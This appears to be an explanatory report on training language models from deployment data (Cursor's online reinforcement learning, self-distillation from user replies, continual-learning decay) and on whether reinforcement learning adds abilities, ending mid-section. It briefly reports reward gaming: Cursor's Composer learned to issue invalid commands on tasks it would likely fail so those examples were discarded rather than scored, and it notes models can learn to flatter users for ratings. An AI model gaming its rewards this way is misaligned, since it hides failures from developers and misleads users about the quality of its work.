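Deployment data seldom come with a grader, so developers have to infer from people's behaviour whether a response was good. Each kind of behaviour is at least partly ambiguous.

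| Signal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether the user liked the response | Whether it was correct; models can also learn to flatter for ratings |
| Accepted edit | That the user thought it good enough to keep | Whether it contains a fault the user missed |
| Retry | That the first response did not settle the matter | Whether it was wrong or the user wanted another option |
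| Follow-up message | Often what was wrong, in words | Whether the user is correcting, changing the request or being polite |
| Later outcome | Whether the work succeeded | Which of the model's actions made the difference |

Later outcomes come closest to what Silver and Sutton mean by a grounded reward, but they are the hardest to collect. An accountant whose tax return passes an audit two years later has no reason to go back to the chat and report it. Software is an exception because a code editor can check an hour later whether the programmer kept the model's code.

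### Cursor's online training

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains two of its models on how programmers respond to the models' output. The smaller one, Tab, suggests the next edit whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

The engineers Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

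0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing in the second case. Training pushes the model towards suggesting an edit only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, though nobody gives it that probability. The reward in the product also depends on the length of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

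The update formula assumes that the suggestions came from the version of the model being updated, so records collected before an update don't meet that assumption afterwards. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their responses and updates the model again, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. The resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had a fifth fewer to look at.

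Composer, Cursor's coding agent, had already trained in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues also train it on interactions with real users, because users are much harder to simulate than their computers. In each cycle, they gather billions of tokens of interactions, turn users' responses into rewards, update the model and test whether it has become worse at anything. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but a cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can run several a day.

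The engineers had to fix the rewards as they went. At first they discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded example could not receive a bad score.

All of this works because every user supplies evidence on the same question. Suppose Cursor wants to know whether a new version of Tab has raised the acceptance rate from 30% to 31%. By a standard statistical rule, it needs about 33,000 suggestions from each version. A programmer who sees 300 suggestions a day would take almost four months to see that many, while Tab receives 400 million requests a day, or 33,000 about every seven seconds. Patel points out that in the online learning companies have shipped so far, the model likewise learns one thing from a huge number of people. But only a company's own staff can teach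 a model what that company's sales spreadsheet means. Jackson and colleagues write that they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but all the results above come from pooled users.

### Turning a reply into a target

In most conversations, users have no equivalent of pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, but a user who gets a poor answer usually writes back. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a way to train on these replies. The method is a form of self-distillation, which trains a model to respond without some extra information as it would respond with it. Here the extra information is the user's reply.

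Call the conversation so far x, the model's response y and the user's reply o. The method has four steps:

1. Record the probability that the model gave to each token of y when it had seen only x.
2. Show the model x and o together, with a note that o is a future message from the user, and have it score the same tokens of y again. It does not write a new response.
3. Compare the two probabilities for each token.
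4. Update the model so that its probabilities without o move towards those it gave with o.

The comparison gives every token its own advantage:

Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

In an example from the paper, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. Suppose the comma has a probability of 0.60 without the complaint in context and 0.03 with it. Its advantage is ln(0.03 / 0.60), or about −3.0, so training makes the model less likely to continue after "YES". The word "YES" might go from 0.70 to 0.90, for an advantage of +0.25. A single reward for the whole answer would have applied equally to the right word and the unwanted ones.

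No person or second model has to judge the user's reply. The method relies on the model's existing ability to understand a complaint, and it turns a correction that would have applied to one conversation into a lasting change. When a reply has nothing to do with the response, as when someone asks for an email and then for 27 × 4, the two sets of probabilities hardly differ, so the model barely changes.

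The researchers tried this on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They took 14,000 conversations from the roughly 3% chosen for signs of feedback, and another 14,000 at random.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
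| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Scores improve slightly on all five tests when the conversations contain feedback. With random conversations, the gains are smaller and two scores fall. A control experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B supports the idea that the signal came from the users' replies. Self-distillation raised its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 46.1, while ordinary fine-tuning on the logged responses cut it to 18.9. The users were complaining about other models' mistakes, so a company that trained on complaints about its own model might do better.

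Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model can adapt to one person. Another language model judged the results and played the user, who preferred concise, casual answers that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, the adapted Qwen3-4B won more than 85% of comparisons with the original, and after 200 it won more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences halfway through another run, the model adapted to the new ones. So a single user can supply enough data to teach some things, at least in simulation. But the model could already write short, casual answers and only had to learn that this user liked them. Learning how a company's billing system works would take much more data.

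Cursor already uses a related method in a product. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a hint at the point in a long attempt where the model went wrong. If the model called a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the hint might list the tools that do. Cursor then trains the model to behave at that point as if it had seen the hint. The company's engineers construct these hints themselves, so the signal does not have to come from a user.

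### Deciding what a reply should change

In one example from Kleine Buening et al., a user asks for a more formal version of an email to a colleague, and the method penalises words like "Hey" and "Quick". That helps if this user always wants formal emails, but the lesson may be wrong if the model serves everyone or the next email is to a friend.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate feedback that should change a model's general behaviour from feedback that applies only sometimes. Their system, SLIFT, first splits a message into single points. Suppose a user replies that an explanation has a factual error and exceeds the word limit, then asks for a cooking analogy and also a poem. The first two points are fixes, because any valid answer to the original request would need them. The analogy is a preference, because it suits only some good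 answers. The request for a poem provides no information about the original task. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points as fixes, 43% as preferences and 38% as nothing to learn from.

SLIFT trains two adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, on top of a frozen model. One learns the fixes by self-distillation and writes the default answer. The other reads the request and the default answer, then either accepts the answer or advises a revision. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for self-distillation on whole messages. A further test on Ministral3-14B shows the benefit of separating fixes from preferences. The full system scored 53.2, while a version that learned preferences as if they were fixes scored 51.1, no better than a version that discarded preferences (51.4).

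These large gains came from simulated users, who are unusually helpful. Li and colleagues had a model judge whether the first piece of feedback on each task was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified a real problem. The feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of the simulated tasks and 50.4% of the real ones. After training on real feedback, Ministral's win rate on similar requests rose by only about one percentage point. Results with simulated users therefore probably overstate what a company could gain from its own logs.

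Many agents receive feedback from software rather than a person. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) have a model read the records of its own attempts and write down general lessons. They then train it by self-distillation to behave as if those lessons were in its context. Once deployed, the new version produces better records for the next round. The developer needs these records, but not a grader or access to the user's system.

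Tests of the method used two small games whose rules the model had to discover. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, Qwen3-4B solved 7.5% of puzzles at the start.

| What the model learned from | In the prompt | After training, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records of its attempts | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Lessons drawn from those records | 18.2% | 21.4% |

Training on the raw records produced almost no improvement. In the other game, Frozen Lake, a smaller model improved from 7.3% to 31.1% with its own lessons but only to 22.7% with a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it. The method looks promising for companies that hold records of millions of agents at work, but a puzzle on a six-by-six grid is very different from office work, and the game shows at every turn whether a move was legal or reached the goal.

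### When learning from users decays

Most of these experiments cover one or a few rounds of training. A model that learned during deployment would go through hundreds, and small errors could build up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) followed small Qwen models that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study ran 127 of these simulations, some covering as long as a year.

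In the first experiments, the model shopped in a simulated online store and initially scored about 13 out of 100. When it trained only on attempts that had actually succeeded, its score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, even when it could see what the customer had said, its score peaked at 52 around the sixth day, fell back to its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

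Kongsilp then added a separate judge that read only the customer's request and reaction. This judge sometimes scored politeness as success. When the model bought nothing for a customer who had asked for loafers, the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave that reaction the top score. In three of five lives, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. A stricter judge, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, kept the score between 53 and 60 for two weeks in four of five lives.

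Those four lives then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct. Clear verdicts were so rare that the model learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was available. Kongsilp suspects this scarcity contributed to the decline but doesn't claim to know the cause.

In a second setting, customer service, customers could not see whether the agent had made the right change in the company's database. They thanked it sincerely and the judge read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the lessons were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. A judge that read reactions better would not have helped, because the customers themselves didn't know whether the agent had succeeded. Professionals who hand over work they can't easily check have much the same problem.

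Even training on correct lessons did damage there. About three quarters of the true successes were airline tasks, which were easier for the models than retail ones. After training only on successes, the larger model's score rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which it had not been trained on. This kind of forgetting is an old problem in continual training, and the training method can reduce it. Dong and colleagues found that their model kept nearly all of its ability to follow instructions when trained on responses it had generated itself, but that this ability declined when it was trained on responses written with the lessons in view.

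Kongsilp used models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the customers were simulated. In the shop, the models mostly just learned to complete a purchase. Larger models would probably judge themselves better, so they may not show the year-long collapse. The polite customer and the hidden database are harder to dismiss because they concern what people reveal and what they know.

### Long context or new weights

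A sceptic might argue that developers don't need to change the model, because it can already learn within a session from its context (the text it has in view), and contexts keep getting longer. New employees often need six months before they are useful. If a model could hold six months of work in its context, it would have the same advantage as an employee with that experience, without any update to its parameters (weights). A customer could also delete the context later, whereas removing something a model has learned in training is much harder.

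Patel takes this objection seriously and answers it with arithmetic about memory. For each token in its context, a model stores a set of intermediate results, known as the key-value cache. In Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, the cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token. The parameters hold far less per token of training text:

70 billion parameters × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

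The difference is about 35 million to one. A million tokens of context, which Patel estimates is about an hour of video, would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice the model's 140 gigabytes. Each user would need a separate cache, and whatever the model worked out for one user would not help anyone else. Patel adds that storing less may be useful in itself, because compression forces a learner to keep the general point and discard the word-for-word record.

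The ratio measures storage, though, and is weak evidence of how much of the stored material is useful. Llama 3 is also an old design, and Patel mentions newer ones that shrink the cache or read only parts of it. His numbers show that keeping six months of work as context in this form takes a lot of memory, but another form could take less.

Experiments give him some further support. Li and colleagues tested six systems that stored past feedback outside the model and looked it up when needed. All six scored lower than the same model with no memory, while updating the model's parameters with SLIFT raised its score. In the Sokoban experiment, lessons in the prompt stopped helping as more were added, and the trained model did better without them than the original model did with them. The models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and the strongest models make much better use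 of a long context.

Patel admits that a model can learn from a single correction within a session, but moving lessons into the weights by ordinary training takes a great many examples, and one user supplies few. He sees self-distillation as one way around this, because it takes a signal from every token and needs no grader. A more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming, is for the model to build a simulation of a user's work and practise there overnight. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, learned Atari games from two hours of play, partly by simulating many moves for each real one. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and the designers of simulated offices already struggle with this.

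### What users do not ask

Deployment data cover the tasks people already use a model for. In the real conversations that Li and colleagues used, 23% of the tasks involved code, 17% were questions or searches for information, and 14% were edits to existing text. Training on these conversations improved open-ended answers and instruction-following but did not change scores on a test of specialist knowledge.

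Users also stop asking for things that a model does badly. A radiologist who gets useless readings of three scans won't send a fourth, so the developer receives the least data on the tasks where the model most needs to improve. Deployment therefore can't easily replace the other sources. Patel himself expects reinforcement learning in designed environments to make a model competent enough for people to use it at work, and on-the-job learning to extend its abilities to related tasks.

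### Consent and ownership

Patel is most interested in records of how an organisation really works, which are also the records that organisations most want to keep private. Providers' terms reflect this. When Anthropic revised its consumer terms in August 2025, it asked people with personal accounts to choose whether it could train on their chats, but the change did not apply to business customers. OpenAI's terms at the time let it train on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, and excluded business data by default. Under such terms, a developer can learn much more about homework, recipes and private emails than about how a business such as a bank works internally.

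Even if the account holder consents to training, an employee's request may contain the contract of a client who didn't. If a model learns from one company and its competitors use the same model, some of the company's knowledge may reach them. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent. They also warn that users might steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated feedback, which their method can't distinguish from honest correction. Training a small model on the user's own device, the setting Kongsilp studied, would keep the records private, but each model would then learn from only one person.

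A company can also change owners after users have agreed to its terms. SpaceX, which has its own AI unit, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) for a reported $60 billion (Moon, 2026). Months earlier, when Cursor introduced Composer 2.5, it had said that the two companies were training a much larger model with their "combined data". Cursor staff later investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

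The buyer also got a product, its customers and a research team for that price, so the price does not show what the data alone is worth. But Cursor shows that a popular product can help a company that did not train its own base model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A rival can download the same model and buy similar tasks from the same vendors, but it can't buy the 400 million daily requests that Cursor gets from programmers. Learning from deployment therefore favours companies that already have many users, especially those whose software records what became of the work. A data vendor like Mercor, or a university laboratory, has to make do with public collections such as WildChat.

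## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw out existing ones?

Designed environments and deployment both train a model on its own attempts, so both depend on what the model can already do. Suppose a base model, one that has only been pre-trained, builds a sound financial model in Excel once in 200 tries. Reinforcement learning might get it to succeed nearly every time. A bank would pay for that improvement, but the ability would have come from the pre-training corpus.

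If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model already has, environments can't replace missing data. Somebody would first have to put the ability into the model by writing out the reasoning or inferring it from text. But if practice can create abilities, a developer without recordings of analysts could make up for the lack with enough good tasks.

### Success in at least one of many attempts

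Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how many of the possible groups of k attempts contain at least one success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

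Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@1, averaged over a set of problems, is the ordinary score. Pass@k at a large k estimates how many of the problems the model can solve at all. It is a poor measure of usefulness, since a customer can't easily find the one right answer among 256 attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@128 can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve each problem in a test in 5% of attempts. If training raises that rate to 90% on six problems in ten and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 60%.

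### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts at each problem.

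The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it along the way.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
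| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the last 300 steps, the model's score rose 16 points on the problems it was training on but only three on new problems, and its pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than four points.

The trained models solved almost no problems that the earlier versions could not. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, a base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, one was solved only after training and four were solved only before it.

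With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model rarely got right. Among 25 such problems in GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24, and the trained model did for 23. Programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test.

Judging whether a solution is valid can be hard, though. The paper presents a base model's answer to an AIME problem as an example of correct reasoning, but the answer contains two errors. The model gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which assesses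 the reasoning as well as the answer, and concludes that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning.

Yue and colleagues also report that a Qwen model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every k they tested, unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning. They conclude that a stronger model's traces can introduce new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more frequent. They attribute this to the number of possible responses, which is so large that a language model can only explore near what it already tends to write. A response far from that is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

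The pattern also appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but cut its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

### New successes behind a falling total

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what it means. A model in training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of them succeeds, its pass rate is probably somewhere near 1/8, and the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is

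(7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

If a model already reliably solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts, its pass@256 on that problem has no room to rise. Ordinary reinforcement learning still keeps updating the model on such problems, which makes its solutions more alike and can make it lose rare successes on other problems. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 (success in a single attempt) on two harder tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

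Chen and colleagues then looked at problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total number it could solve fell. Some of the apparent gains may be due to chance, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

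A second experiment is harder to explain by chance. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Such groups of attempts give no signal under the group-relative method, so they gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. The model then learned to avoid the wrong answers it had just tried. Their final method concentrates the updates on problems that the model seldom or never solves.

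| Test | Base model, pass@256 | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Updates concentrated on rarely solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method also raised pass@1, for example from 28.5% to 37.1% on OlympiadBench. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found results at least partly from how developers train models, and they can avoid it. The evidence that training expands the range of problems a model can solve is weaker, because three of the four scores in the last column are within half a point of the base model's, and the ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30.

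### Longer training and harder tasks

Some researchers reply that the training runs in these studies were too short. They usually cite ProRL, an NVIDIA project that trained a small model for thousands of steps and reported new abilities on puzzles where the base model did poorly.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) resumed training a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Another 134 hours of the same training, with 16 attempts per problem, raised its mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.0. With 512 attempts per problem, it reached 62.9 in 123 hours and was still improving. More exploration evidently helped, but these are single-attempt scores, so they don't show whether the original base model could match the trained model at a large k. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved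 slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, took the puzzles of Manufactoria, an old browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for solving them. No model could have seen that language in its corpus. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of zero, meaning it solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to improve it because no attempt earned a reward.

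The researchers then trained it in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, the model earned partial credit for each test case its program handled correctly. It still completed fewer than 1% of the puzzles.
2. The grader then switched to pass or fail. For some 450 steps almost nothing happened, and then the success rate shot up to nearly 100%.

Nobody had shown the model a solution. The designers' partial credit was enough to help it progress until it could find one, so in this case a good grader replaced demonstrations.

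In Sun and colleagues' other experiments, trained models could handle harder versions of familiar tasks and some combinations of them, but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study of mathematics problems, similarly found that models often scored above 69% on the separate skills they had practised but remained near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

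Even a jump from zero to 100% doesn't prove that every part of the skill is new. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 10⁻²⁰, so it would fail every attempt a researcher could realistically run. If training raises each step to 95%, the chance of finishing becomes 36%. The model can now solve a puzzle it never solved before, though it could already do each step some of the time. To a customer this is a new ability, but the model's earlier success on individual steps matters a great deal to someone deciding which data to collect.

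### Old skills in new combinations

Several experiments directly test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first made sure a model knew a set of simple functions that transform a string of characters. A function might reverse the string or double each letter. After reinforcement learning on combinations of these functions, the model could handle pairs it had never seen together and chains longer than any it had trained on. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

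*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a partly contrary finding from chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to chains of three to five parts if supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model trained with reinforcement learning on chains of symbol-rewriting rules learned to merge several steps into one, and solved problems that the pre-trained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. This depended on whether pre-training had organised the basic rules into usable procedures.

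The three studies disagree about how much ability a model needs before reinforcement learning begins. In all three, however, the model already had the component skills by then.

### A corpus with known contents

In most of this research, the base models learned from enormous corpora that outsiders can't inspect, so when a trained model does something new, nobody can rule out that the corpus contained it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (not the Yue cited earlier) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by writing the whole corpus themselves. The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

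A program generated arithmetic word problems, each from a network of quantities that depended on one another. The number of operations set the difficulty. The program then put the network into a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, so the same calculation could appear in either one. Because the program built each problem from its network, the researchers knew every correct intermediate step.

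The researchers trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of these problems. This design supports causal claims for three reasons. They knew exactly what each model had seen, and kept the data for each training stage separate. They could change one factor, such as the difficulty of the practice problems, and hold the rest fixed. They also counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so models got no credit for lucky guesses or errors that cancelled out.

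In the main experiment, pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Different copies of the model then practised on different ranges of difficulty.

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, practice raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found.
- Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on that range. It also did so on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed.
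- Practice that was too easy or too hard brought much less. The best-matched practice raised pass@128 by up to 42%.

Zhang and colleagues call this middle range the model's edge of competence. It resembles the range of pass rates that environment buyers look for, but here the benefit extended to problems beyond that range. The result explains why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which any modern corpus covers heavily, whereas Sun and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues used tasks that such a corpus hardly covers.

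Another experiment varied the share of pre-training data that came from a second setting. Pre-training included full-length problems in the first setting but only the simplest, two-operation problems in the second. All the models then went through reinforcement learning equally on both. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skill to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

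This is encouraging for developers, because simple examples were enough for the model to learn the rest through practice. But 1% of this corpus was only about 100 million tokens. In a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, it would be 300 billion, far more than people have written about reading scans or adjusting machine clamps. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the share or the absolute amount matters, and the cost of filling a gap in coverage depends heavily on the answer.

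The last comparison divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training on worked solutions and reinforcement learning, both using problems with 11 to 14 operations. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on harder problems with 15 to 20 operations. Giving reinforcement learning 20% of the budget produced the best pass@1 on problems close to the training range, while giving it 80% worked better on the hardest problems.

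Such small models trained only on arithmetic word problems may behave differently from large ones. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can add abilities under known conditions, but not how often those conditions hold in commercial models.

### Starting without reasoning traces

Two much larger models provide evidence on whether developers need to supply written reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained with reinforcement learning directly after pre-training. Yue and colleagues describe this "zero" setting as one without supervised fine-tuning. Many other groups then copied the approach.

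Its success showed that a model can develop long written reasoning without a set of demonstrations, but not that the reasoning came from practice. Yue and colleagues cite several studies in which base models checked and revised their work before any reinforcement learning. The base model with the cancelling errors does this too. When it arrives at a negative number of residents, it writes that there must be a mistake and starts again. It could have learned this from people's writing or from other models' reasoning traces in its training data.

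Microsoft AI tried to rule out the second possibility with a model it released in June 2026. Its paper, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes pre-training on 30 trillion tokens of human-written material, including web pages, books, papers and public code. The team used no text generated by language models at this stage and tried to remove any that its sources contained. Mid-training added 3.55 trillion tokens, with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code. The team says the model had no exposure to reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, which ran for thousands of steps.

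The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, 94.5% on AIME 2026 and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token.

This is strong evidence that a developer can reach this level in mathematics and programming without buying reasoning traces from experts or copying them from another model. It also fits the NVIDIA experiment in which a model learned almost nothing from human-written solutions. In these two subjects, practice with a reliable grader seems to produce better traces than people have written.

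The evidence is weaker on whether models need written reasoning at all. A filter that removes machine-written text would still leave textbooks, tutorials and forum threads in which people describe how they work. A thread in which someone proposes a proof, learns why it fails and repairs it is fairly close to a reasoning trace.

Some machine-written traces may also have survived. Since early 2025, users have posted reasoning models' output in forums, blogs and code repositories, and students have handed it in as their own. Filters can't reliably recognise such text once someone has edited it. If Microsoft's filter missed one token in 10,000, 3 billion tokens of machine-written text would remain, though only a fraction would be reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' second experiment found an effect at 1% exposure, which suggests that a little exposure can matter, but these traces would be far rarer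 than that.

A final score also cannot show where an ability came from. A model that scores 97.0% after reinforcement learning may have been able to solve nearly all the same problems beforehand, if given a thousand attempts at each.

### How much is still imitation

Some researchers go further and hold that most of what a finished language model can do still comes from learning to imitate human text by predicting it, and that reinforcement learning makes a comparatively small adjustment.

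One argument gives pre-training most of the credit because it raises a model's chance of success by a much larger ratio, but that ratio is a poor measure of how useful reinforcement learning is. A model that produced random tokens would have essentially no chance of writing a correct 500-token proof. Pre-training might raise that chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning might then raise it to 90%. The first improvement is vastly larger as a ratio, but nobody would rely on a tool that works once in a thousand tries.

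Another argument is that reinforcement learning has not thoroughly rebuilt models, because the reasoning they write is still mostly recognisable language. A grader that checks only the final answer does not reward readable reasoning, so a thoroughly rebuilt model might be expected to drift into a private shorthand. This evidence is at most suggestive, because a model's reasoning could stay readable while the way it chooses its next step changes completely, and that choice is probably what reinforcement learning affects most.

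The claim is plausible as a description of where a model's knowledge comes from, but it does not establish a limit on what the model can learn to do with that knowledge through practice. The Manufactoria result shows that a model can go from never solving a type of problem to nearly always solving it.

### What would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would start from a capable base model whose training data is public and searchable, such as Olmo 3. The researchers would pick a skill that a program can grade and that a search shows to be absent from the data. They would then give the base model every reasonable chance to show the skill, with example answers in the prompt so that it formats its answers correctly, and perhaps 100,000 attempts at each problem instead of 256.

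After reinforcement learning, researchers could measure the probability that the base model assigns to each step of the trained model's successful solutions. If every step was fairly likely, reinforcement learning taught the model to chain together things it could already do. If the solutions depended on a step that the base model would take once in a billion tries, reinforcement learning added an ability. Training a second copy of the model to imitate the base model's own rare successes would show whether reinforcement learning was necessary.

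The experiment should also use long tasks. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters that answer a question in a single response. In an environment, a model can run a program, read the error message and learn something that was in neither its corpus nor its prompt. Yue and colleagues propose this kind of interaction as a way past the limits they found.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "new", so no experimental result would settle it. Yuan and colleagues count a new combination of old skills as a new skill, but someone who cares only about the component skills will not. A developer who wants to add a missing ability can avoid the argument by testing its own model on the task a few hundred times. If the model sometimes builds a sound workbook, the developer should buy tasks. If it always fails but can handle the separate parts, a grader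 that gives partial credit may be enough. If it can't do the parts either, more practice is unlikely to help until someone supplies examples of them.

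## How much information does each source supply?

A written trace gives the model a target at every token, while reinforcement learning may give it a single score for an attempt of thousands of tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that moving from next-token prediction to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

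### Counting the bits

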